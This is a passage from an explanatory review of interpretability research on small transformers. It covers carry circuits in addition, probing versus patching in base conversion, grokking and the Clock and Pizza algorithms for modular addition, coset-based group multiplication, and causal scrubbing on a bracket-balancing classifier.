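| Selection of the column that decides the carry | No component identified | No |
| Borrows in subtraction | Patching in two networks trained on both operations | Delivery yes, but not where the network resolves them |

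The "uncertain" value is the distinctive part of the algorithm. Any correct procedure has to treat a column that sums to 9 differently from one that sums to 8, but a network could distinguish them using the base sum instead of a separate status.

The timing also differs from the written algorithm, which resolves every carry by the equals sign. Probes could read the resolved carry in the networks only later, around when the network needed it for the answer. The algorithm therefore seems to describe the right quantities but not exactly when the network computes them.

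The search missed heads that could stand in for one another in subtraction, because it ablated them one at a time. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the components it had found in a six-digit network trained on addition and subtraction, the network always got the sign right. But its accuracy fell to about half its original level on subtractions with positive answers, and lower still on those with negative answers. Patching the missing heads as a group changed the answer digit every time, while patching any one of them did almost nothing. Restoring about ten components brought accuracy back to at least 94%.

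These networks also contained a trace of a shortcut. At the first token, they used the fact that subtracting from a number that starts with 8 or 9 is more likely to give a positive answer. This guess is sometimes wrong, so later steps presumably have to correct it.

### How a carry patch can mislead

Kruthoff (2024) gives some independent support in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, finding that in two-layer networks the first layer mostly added the digits in each column, and the second determined where a carry was needed and applied it. But two recent studies show why even a successful patch needs careful interpretation.

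Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. In one column, patching a single position with activations from another question changed the answer digit to match that question's carry in up to 84% of cases. But they had matched the questions so that the column's sum before the carry was nearly always the same. Suppose that sum is 23, and the carry is 10 in the original question and 5 in the other. The totals are 33 and 28, so a successful patch changes the digit from 3 to 8. The patch could be transferring either the carry of 5 or the finished total of 28. Testing pairs of questions with different column sums would distinguish these possibilities.

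The same ambiguity could affect patches in the addition networks. Quirke and colleagues reduced it by patching the connections into the MLP that applies the carry, instead of only the MLP's output.

A more serious problem arises when researchers train an intervention to succeed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for a carry in two-digit addition. They found a two-dimensional part of the residual stream where a patch changed the answer by 10, as adding or removing a carry would, but ablating it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

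Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the trained patch having joined two unrelated directions. One separates questions that have a carry from those that don't, and the other moves the answer up or down by 10. The model need not connect them in its own calculation. In a further test, they used the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no real carry would do. They call the result a *parasite feature*. The main patches in the small addition networks swapped the outputs of whole components and involved no search for directions that worked, so they leave less room for this error.

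### A formula whose steps the probes could read

Darade and Thorat's task was to find one digit of a number written in another base. In base 16, the columns stand for 1, 16, 256 and so on, so 255 is 15 sixteens and 15 ones. The network receives a number N, a base B and a column D, counted from 0 at the right. The correct answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the steps are as follows.

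| D | Bᴰ | N / Bᴰ | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

Three ten-layer transformers were trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They averaged 99.83% accuracy on number-base pairs that were not in the training data.

This is weaker evidence of a general method than high accuracy in addition is. There are only 29,000 pairs of a number and a base, and the training data included about 28,000 of them. Nearby numbers also have similar digits. In base 16, for example, 250 and 251 both have 15 in the sixteens column. A network could therefore reach high accuracy by storing answers and interpolating between them.

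The probes seemed to show that the network followed the formula, with the values appearing in roughly the formula's order. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes on the residual stream at each token and measured their success by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At the token holding the value of D, Bᴰ was readable after the first layer with an R² of 1.00. The quotient N / Bᴰ was readable there two layers later with an R² of 0.96, both before and after rounding. The answer was most readable late in the network, at the positions that produce the output, with an R² of 0.94.

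A linear formula in N, B and D predicted the same quantities with an R² of only 0.25 to 0.50, so the probes were not just exploiting simple correlations with the input. But probes could already read many of the intermediate values in networks with random starting weights. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1. Even random layers mix the inputs into hundreds of different values, and a linear probe can combine these to approximate quantities that nobody trained the network to compute.

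### What the output positions read from the D token

If the network follows the formula in the order the probes suggest, it computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output positions. Darade and Thorat tested this by blocking the output positions' attention to the D token in different layers, numbered 0 to 9, and leaving all other attention unchanged.

| Layers with this route blocked | Accuracy |
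|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |

The network's output depends mostly on what the output positions read in early layers, especially layer 1. Probes decode the quotients best after layer 2, but by then the output positions had usually read the information they use. This timing doesn't show whether that information included the quotients, because probes could already decode them quite well in earlier layers.

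Patching gave a much clearer answer. For each question, Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the output positions read from the D token in every layer with the corresponding information from a second question. The two questions differed in only one of N, B and D.

Suppose the original question is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, with the answer 15. The second question has N = 200 instead, so its quotient rounds down to 12. If the output positions get the quotient from the D token, the patch should change the answer to 12. In the experiment, changing N this way never changed the answer.

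The same test applies to Bᴰ. If the second question has B = 10, the patch would supply 10 in place of 16, and the network would divide 255 by 10, round down to 25 and take the remainder after division by 16, which gives 9. But changing only B never altered the answer here either. When the questions differed in D, the network gave the second question's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore use the D token to select which column to report, even though the residual stream at that token also contains the quotient.

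Darade and Thorat also searched for a smaller circuit, and found that keeping about a fifth of the possible attention connections gave 93.40% accuracy. In this circuit, N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, and no route carries N or B to the D token. The network could therefore answer most questions without being able to form the quotient at the D token. The three networks' circuits were almost identical, sharing 17 of 18 routes. Because accuracy fell, the full network must also use some of the connections the search removed.

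### Information that a network contains but does not use

Earlier work on language had found this gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, almost as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Without them, accuracy fell to just over 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

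Untrained networks can produce the same effect without any pretrained vectors. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for the chemical properties of molecules did nearly as well on a randomly initialised network as on the trained one, with scores within 0.036 of each other for every property.

A low probe score also doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant, because probes can miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probing and patching disagreed in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

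Amnesic probing connects the two kinds of evidence by removing the information a probe relies on and testing whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes this method and notes that the removal must be complete without damaging unrelated information. Darade and Thorat's patches avoid that difficulty by replacing the information with values from another real question.

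### Why this does not establish a shortcut

The patches rule out the procedure that the probes suggested, in which the network calculates the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output. The network could still calculate the quotient, and the rest of the formula, at the output positions, which receive N, B and D separately and have several layers in which to combine them. Darade and Thorat make the same point and leave this final step unexplained.

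Other procedures fit the evidence equally well. For a given base and column, the digit depends only on which range N falls into, so the network could learn the range boundaries without dividing. It could also add up many partial numerical patterns, as the language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* do. The boundary method would be exact if the network learned every boundary correctly, while the patterns might work only near the training examples.

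Withholding a block of consecutive numbers, such as 430 to 459, in every base would help distinguish these possibilities. A network that calculates the formula should still do well, but one that interpolates would have no close neighbours to use in the middle of the block.

A more direct test would look for the quotient inside the output positions. For N = 31, B = 16 and D = 0, the quotient is 31 and the answer is 15. A researcher could take a component that seems to hold the quotient and patch its value into a question with base 10. If later layers still have to take the remainder, the answer should become 1, the remainder of 31 divided by 10. If the component already holds the finished digit, the answer should be 15.

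## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival accounts of the same networks

Several procedures fit the base-conversion network because nobody had traced its last step. Researchers have studied small networks that do modular addition much more closely, but they still describe them in different ways. In modular addition, sums wrap round at the modulus, so 8 + 6 = 2 with modulus 12. Researchers can test every possible pair of inputs, and the fully trained networks in this section get nearly all of them right, so the disagreement is about which genuine algorithm they use.

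### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation *grokking*.

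The final network represents each number as an angle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and the same for the second. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

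Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. With only one frequency, the right answer's lead is tiny, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number one above it scores −1.97.

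The ablations strongly supported these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also kept only the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines, which halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

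All these ablations act after the network has combined *a* and *b*, so they do not show how it combines them, which is the subject of the later dispute. The evidence on that step came from individual MLP units. For 433 of the 512 units, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But a unit that adds two cosines and replaces negative totals with zero also has a roughly quadratic response, so a good quadratic fit does not show that the attention heads had already multiplied the inputs.

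### Why generalisation comes late

Nanda and colleagues used the five final frequencies to look for the algorithm earlier in training. They calculated *restricted loss* by keeping only those frequencies in the output scores, which measures how well the trigonometric method works by itself. For *excluded loss*, they removed the frequencies and used only training pairs, so this loss stays low while the network can rely on memorised answers.

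| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, with no change yet in test loss |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss and the size of the weights fell sharply |

The jump in test accuracy came in the last phase, after the algorithm had formed. The likely cause is *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorised answers do, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards that method and then removes the memorised part. The networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or something with a similar effect. When there was enough training data, test accuracy rose without a delay.

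Researchers can calculate restricted and excluded loss only once they know the final network's frequencies, so they can use them to explain the delay afterwards but not to predict when it will end. Barez and colleagues report that the idea of two competing circuits has successfully predicted other phenomena. These include *ungrokking*, in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on fewer examples, and *semi-grokking*, in which late generalisation is only partial.

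Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that the output weights form a circle before the embeddings do. The training signals that reach the embeddings then lie in the plane of that circle, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it, so the embeddings settle into a matching circle. A general theory of classifiers predicts that 97 possible answers should spread out over 96 dimensions, but Tan and colleagues calculate that this would improve the loss only slightly and greatly increase the weight-decay penalty. Their theory starts from a single plane, and therefore a single frequency, so it does not explain why a network like Nanda and colleagues' ends up with five.

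### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues found two ways a network can get from two separate numbers to their sum. Both are easiest to follow with modulus 12, where each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the last.

To add 8 and 6, the *Clock* algorithm adds their angles. These are 240 and 180 degrees, which makes 420. Taking away a full turn leaves 60 degrees, which is the angle for 2. This is the trigonometric algorithm described above. The network holds coordinates instead of angles, with 8 at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 at (−1, 0). The two identities give

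(−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5
(−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

and the point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees. Every term multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. An attention head can do this kind of multiplication, because its weights can depend on one input while the values it copies depend on the other.

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210 degrees. The inputs are 60 degrees apart, so the midpoint's distance from the centre is cos(60°/2) = 0.87. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2. For other pairs that add up to 2, such as 0 and 2 or 9 and 5, the midpoint lies on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

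An MLP can double the direction without multiplying the inputs, because it can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos(2t) for any angle t. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, the first coordinate becomes 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61 for the second coordinate. The resulting point is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2.

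The Pizza's weakness is pairs of opposite points. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 0. The score formulas show the same problem:

Clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because two inputs that are nearly opposite at one frequency may not be at another. One network trained with modulus 59 used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 but 0.93 at frequency 17.

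That network had constant attention, meaning its heads always gave both inputs the same weight. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every answer wrong for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a reasonable fit. A similar network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. It had perfect accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

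### Two measures and the effect of attention

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the score of an answer responds to small changes in each input's embedding. A network that uses only the average of the two embeddings responds in the same way to both, so its value is 1. In a Clock, the response to one input depends on the other, so the value is lower. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one scored 0.33.

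*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. It is the score's average spread among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A Pizza should have a low value, because the difference determines most of the variation in the score. The values for the two networks were 0.17 and 0.85. When the measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the sign of a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out a Clock.

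They then mixed each head's learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention became Pizzas and those with mostly learned attention became Clocks, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change came at a higher proportion of learned attention. They suggest this is because a wider MLP is more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. Consistent with this, they found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully learned attention, though it took several attempts.

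The classification leaves out many networks. Some seem to be hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### A more abstract description

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. With modulus 12, for example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10,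 and only 2 is in both sets.

Sets such as {2, 5, 8, 11} are called *cosets*. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would produce such sets, so McCracken and colleagues define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 is one more than twice 59. A unit that responds most strongly when the answer is 10 therefore also responds strongly when the answer is 3 or 17. Units at another frequency respond to a different set around 10, and adding the responses across frequencies gives 10 the highest score.

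This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their theorem, when the modulus is 59, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than 10% of the maximum score. When the modulus is 5,900, eight are enough. The numbers of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs closely followed a logarithmic curve.

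The prediction supports the general description but cannot show how the network combines *a* and *b*, because, as McCracken and colleagues accept, Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features in very different ways. Their results on single units are more relevant to this question. They found that units in the first MLP layer mostly respond to a sum of two cosines, one for each input, while Nanda and colleagues had modelled them with quadratic formulas.

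### Is the Pizza a flattened version of the same surface?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, used this finding to argue that ordinary and constant attention lead to essentially the same algorithm. Before negative values become zero, the total entering a unit is approximately

cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

where p and q are fixed angles that the unit has learned. If p equals q, this total is

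(cos wa + cos wb) cos p − (sin wa + sin wb) sin p

The inputs affect it only through the two quantities in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. So across all input pairs, the units at one frequency trace out a filled disc. If p and q vary independently from unit to unit, the totals depend on all four sines and cosines separately, and the input pairs form a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus.

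A true Clock would have a circle at this stage, with coordinates cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which no sum of separate terms for *a* and *b* can produce.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs: a transformer with ordinary attention, a transformer with constant attention, a plain MLP that received the sum of the two embeddings, and a plain MLP that received them concatenated. In the first three designs, p and q were mostly close together, which gives a disc. The fourth had a torus. They also plotted one frequency from a Clock that Zhong and colleagues had published, and it was also a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of its variation.

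This is good evidence against the original account of the Clock, in which the attention heads do most of the multiplying. The theorem doesn't add much to that evidence, because it rules out a Clock by assuming that each unit receives a sum without products. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real units fit that assumption.

With ordinary attention, however, some units also had a term that depends on a + b, so the attention heads were doing a little multiplication. The positions of the units' strongest responses differed slightly between the two transformers, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. On a standard statistical distance between distributions, the transformers were 0.03 apart, while their distances from the side-by-side MLP were 0.17 and 0.20. The transformers differed much more in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.78 on the same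 scale, though some individual networks were still impossible to tell apart.

The disc and the difference in gradients are compatible. The disc describes the values that reach the MLP for actual numbers, whereas a gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding slightly, to a point that matches no number. In a network with ordinary attention, that movement can change the attention pattern as well as the value being copied.

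| Aspect | Ordinary attention compared with constant attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same, since both can be right on every pair |
| Final scores | Both add up waves in a + b − c |
| Values entering the MLP | Nearly the same, mostly discs |
| Work done by attention | Some multiplication with ordinary attention, only addition with constant attention |
| Response to small changes in an embedding | Often different |

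On real inputs, the two transformers are much more alike than the names Clock and Pizza suggest. Zhong and colleagues were still right that attention strength changes the computation, and their Pizza algorithm describes more networks than they had thought. A useful next experiment would be to remove the a + b term from the units of a supposed Clock and check whether it still answers correctly.

### Groups and cosets

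Modular addition is one example of combining the elements of a *group*. A group is a set of actions in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single action in the set, and every action has one in the set that undoes it. For example, the turns of a clock's hour hand by a whole number of hours form a group with 12 actions.

Another example is rearranging three cards in a row, which can be done in six ways. Order matters here, since swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

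The six rearrangements fall into three pairs, according to where they send the card in place 1. Two leave it there, and these form a smaller group, called a *subgroup*. Two move it to place 2, and two move it to place 3. Each pair is a coset of the subgroup. In general, a coset consists of every action in a subgroup followed by the same further action. Cosets can also have the further action first, which here would sort the rearrangements by which card arrives in place 1.

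The main experiments used the 120 rearrangements of five objects, so there were 14,400 pairs to learn. The networks had separate embeddings for the two inputs, a single hidden layer and no attention. They too memorised first and generalised late. Below, *xy* means doing *y* first and then *x*.

### Multiplying matrices or comparing cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each action so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one action after the other. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the trigonometric algorithm. For rearrangements of five cards, the most obvious choice is a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if the card in place *i* moves to place *j*.

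In their account, the embeddings store the matrices for *x* and *y*, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output weights compare the product with each possible answer *z*. The score for *z* is the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for undoing *z* and then doing *xy*. For the 5 × 5 grid, the trace is the number of cards that stay in place. If *z* is the right answer, no cards move, so its score is the highest.

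The network studied in detail relied on two representations. One only records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. The other, called the *standard* representation, is a 4 × 4 version of the grid without a part common to all rearrangements. The traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix for *xy* almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponds to the standard matrix for *xy* raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

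Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and concluded that it compares cosets. For example, a unit might check whether *xy* moves the card in place 1 to place 5. If *y* moves that card to place *m*, and *x* moves the card in place *n* to place 5, then *xy* makes the move exactly when *m* = *n*.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
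|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of *x*, from *n* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution of *y*, from *m* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions cancel exactly when *m* = *n*. For *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, the total is 4, so the unit is active, which means *xy* does not make the move. For *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the total is −2, which the unit turns into zero, the same value as for a match, so a second unit with the signs reversed covers that case. There are 25 combinations of starting and final places, and together the results identify *xy*.

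### Evidence that fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication is also consistent with cosets. In the card example, the 25 yes-or-no results of the coset checks are exactly the entries of the 5 × 5 matrix for *xy*, so recovering that matrix from the hidden layer does not show that the network multiplied matrices to get it. The trace is the number of cards that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, which is also the number of these 25 cosets that contain both *xy* and *z*. Both accounts therefore predict similar scores, and both predict that removing the information about *xy* will ruin the answers.

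Other evidence favoured cosets. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, over 99.2% of the hidden units showed at least some concentration on cosets, and most gave almost the same value to all members of a coset. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this. When Stander and colleagues removed the units that showed no such concentration, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the odd-or-even representation.

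They then changed the networks in ways that should help or harm them if the coset account is right. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, because the contributions no longer cancelled, while reversing both signs left accuracy at 100%. Replacing the hidden layer's nonlinear function with an absolute value lowered the loss, as expected if the computation depends on whether a total is zero.

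| Evidence | Matrix multiplication | Coset comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the trace | Predicted | Predicted, as a count of shared cosets |
| Removing information about *xy* ruins the answers | Predicted | Predicted |
| Units give the same value to all members of a coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Each unit uses only one representation | Predicted | Only partly explained |
| An absolute value lowers the loss | Not predicted | Predicted |

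The fourth row is hard to explain with cosets. A quantity that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, including a trivial one that assigns the same number to every action, but each unit in the trained networks used only one representation.

### A unified account and its accuracy bounds

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both properties. With four cards, each corner of a tetrahedron can stand for one card, and every rearrangement of the cards is then a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. Five cards need five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the matrices of the standard representation rearrange these points in the same way.

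Each hidden unit uses two of the points, **b** and **b′**, and a direction **a** that all the units in the circuit share. If ρ(x) is the matrix for *x*, the contributions of the two inputs are

from x: **b** · ρ(x)**a**
from y: −**a** · ρ(y)**b′**

Each contribution uses the entries of one representation's matrix, the property Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Each can also take only five values, because a rearrangement can move a given point to only five places. The rearrangements that move that point to the same place form a coset, which gives the pattern Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single input to a single unit, having both properties is equivalent to having this form.

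Their account also explains how the units work together, which neither earlier account fully did. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden layer could multiply matrices. The coset account did not determine which numbers the units should assign to the cosets, which matters because a unit can't separate matches from mismatches if many mismatched pairs also give totals near zero. In the new account, there is at least one unit for every pair of points, and the total depends only on how *z* differs from *xy*. The network therefore treats all 14,400 input pairs the same way.

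This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the group's other 4 × 4 representation much less often than the standard one. For the standard representation, the smallest suitable set has five points, so a complete circuit needs 25 units. For the other, the smallest set has ten points, so the circuit needs 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by trying to use them to prove lower bounds on accuracy, with a method called compact proofs (explained in a later section). For each network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the proposed account exactly. The program then calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised version, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead on an input is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input.

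They did this for 100 networks trained on five objects. Testing every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The program based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its average guarantee was only 50.4% because it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

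Inspection showed that 45 of the networks did not fit the unified account. In some, the direction **a** varied between units, and in others, some pairs of points had no unit. For the 55 that fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The bounds therefore revealed gaps in the explanation, even though every network showed both properties that the earlier accounts started from.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and got results in the same direction as before. The interventions' success was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though failure could have counted against it. A high accuracy bound, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but a bound of zero does not show that the coset account is false, because the program may have allowed for larger errors than the network makes.

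## Balanced brackets: testing a counting algorithm

Researchers who choose interventions by hand can easily pick ones that don't distinguish between several explanations, as the coset experiments showed. Causal scrubbing instead derives the interventions from the explanation being tested. Redwood Research developed the method partly on a small network that checks whether brackets balance, a task with a short, familiar algorithm.

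### Counting brackets

The counting algorithm reads the string from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The running total is the nesting depth. A string is balanced if and only if the depth ends at zero and never falls below zero. Ending at zero means that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and falling below zero means that a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

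| Brackets read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in "(())()" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Depth in "())(()" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

Both strings have three brackets of each kind, so only the second test separates them. Many of the bracket networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained did not perform this test.

The algorithm works equally well from right to left, if closing brackets add 1 and opening brackets subtract 1.

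### Redwood Research's classifier

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tested an explanation of a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The network read a marker followed by a string of up to 40 brackets, and gave its answer at the marker. Its heads could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The network was 99.99% accurate on random strings.

Earlier work by the same team suggested that the network counts from right to left, probably because it produces its answer at the left-hand end. An attention head takes averages, so the network tracks a proportion instead of a running total. Let p(i) be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end of the string. The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets if p(1) is 1/2, and the depth never falls below zero if no p(i) is greater than 1/2. For "())(()", the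 proportions from right to left are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, so the string fails at the third bracket from the end, where the proportion is greater than 1/2.

The explanation gives each part of the network a job:

- One first-layer head, the *averaging head*, spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and all later ones. Opening and closing brackets contribute vectors that point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the head's output is close to (2p − 1)**v**, where **v** is a fixed vector.
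- The MLPs in the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no results.
- Two *count heads*, one in the second layer and one in the third, carry the result of the equal-count test to the marker.
- The other third-layer head, the *horizon head*, checks that the depth test succeeded at every position. Redwood calls this the horizon test.

The training data also included some strings that other networks had misclassified. This network did poorly on them too, and the researchers left them out of their tests. The explanation therefore covers only the network's success on random strings. Even if the explanation is right, the network only approximates a genuine algorithm, because it gets some strings wrong.

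### How causal scrubbing works

Suppose a component computes only the result of one test. Its output on any other string with the same result should then serve just as well. If a component doesn't matter at all, its output on any string should do. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements of this kind that an explanation allows:

1. Pick a random string as the reference and note the correct answer for it.
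2. Start at the network's output. For each component that supposedly computes some quantity, pick a random string for which that quantity has the same value as for the reference, and use the component's output on that string.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, use their outputs on an unrelated random string.
4. If the explanation also says where a component gets its information, treat that component's inputs in the same way, and continue back towards the tokens.
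5. Compare the network's answer with the correct answer for the reference, and average the loss over many references.

Suppose the reference is the balanced string "(())" and the explanation is that the count heads test only for equal counts. Scrubbing could then use the following strings.

| Component | Replacement string | Why the explanation allows it |
|---|---|---|
| First count head | "()()" | Equal counts, like the reference |
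| Second count head | "))((" | Equal counts, like the reference |
| Horizon head | "()))" | From the right, the depth never falls below zero |
| Everything else | "((()" | Supposedly irrelevant |

The network never runs on "(())" itself, and three of the four replacement strings are unbalanced. If the explanation is right, the network should still answer "balanced".

Redwood reports the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

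recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original, the loss of the untouched network, was 0.0003. L_random, the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the strings, was 4.30. A scrubbed loss of 0.52 therefore gives (4.30 − 0.52) / 4.30, or 88%.

### A missing feature that the score did not reveal

The explanation with just the equal-count and horizon tests recovered 88% of the loss. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, so the replacements mostly made it reject strings it should have accepted.

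The replacement "))((" in the example shows how this can happen. The count heads also respond to whether the first bracket is an opening one. The algorithm doesn't need this check, because a string that starts with a closing bracket always fails one of the other tests. Replacing a count head's output with its output on "))((" therefore adds evidence that the reference is unbalanced.

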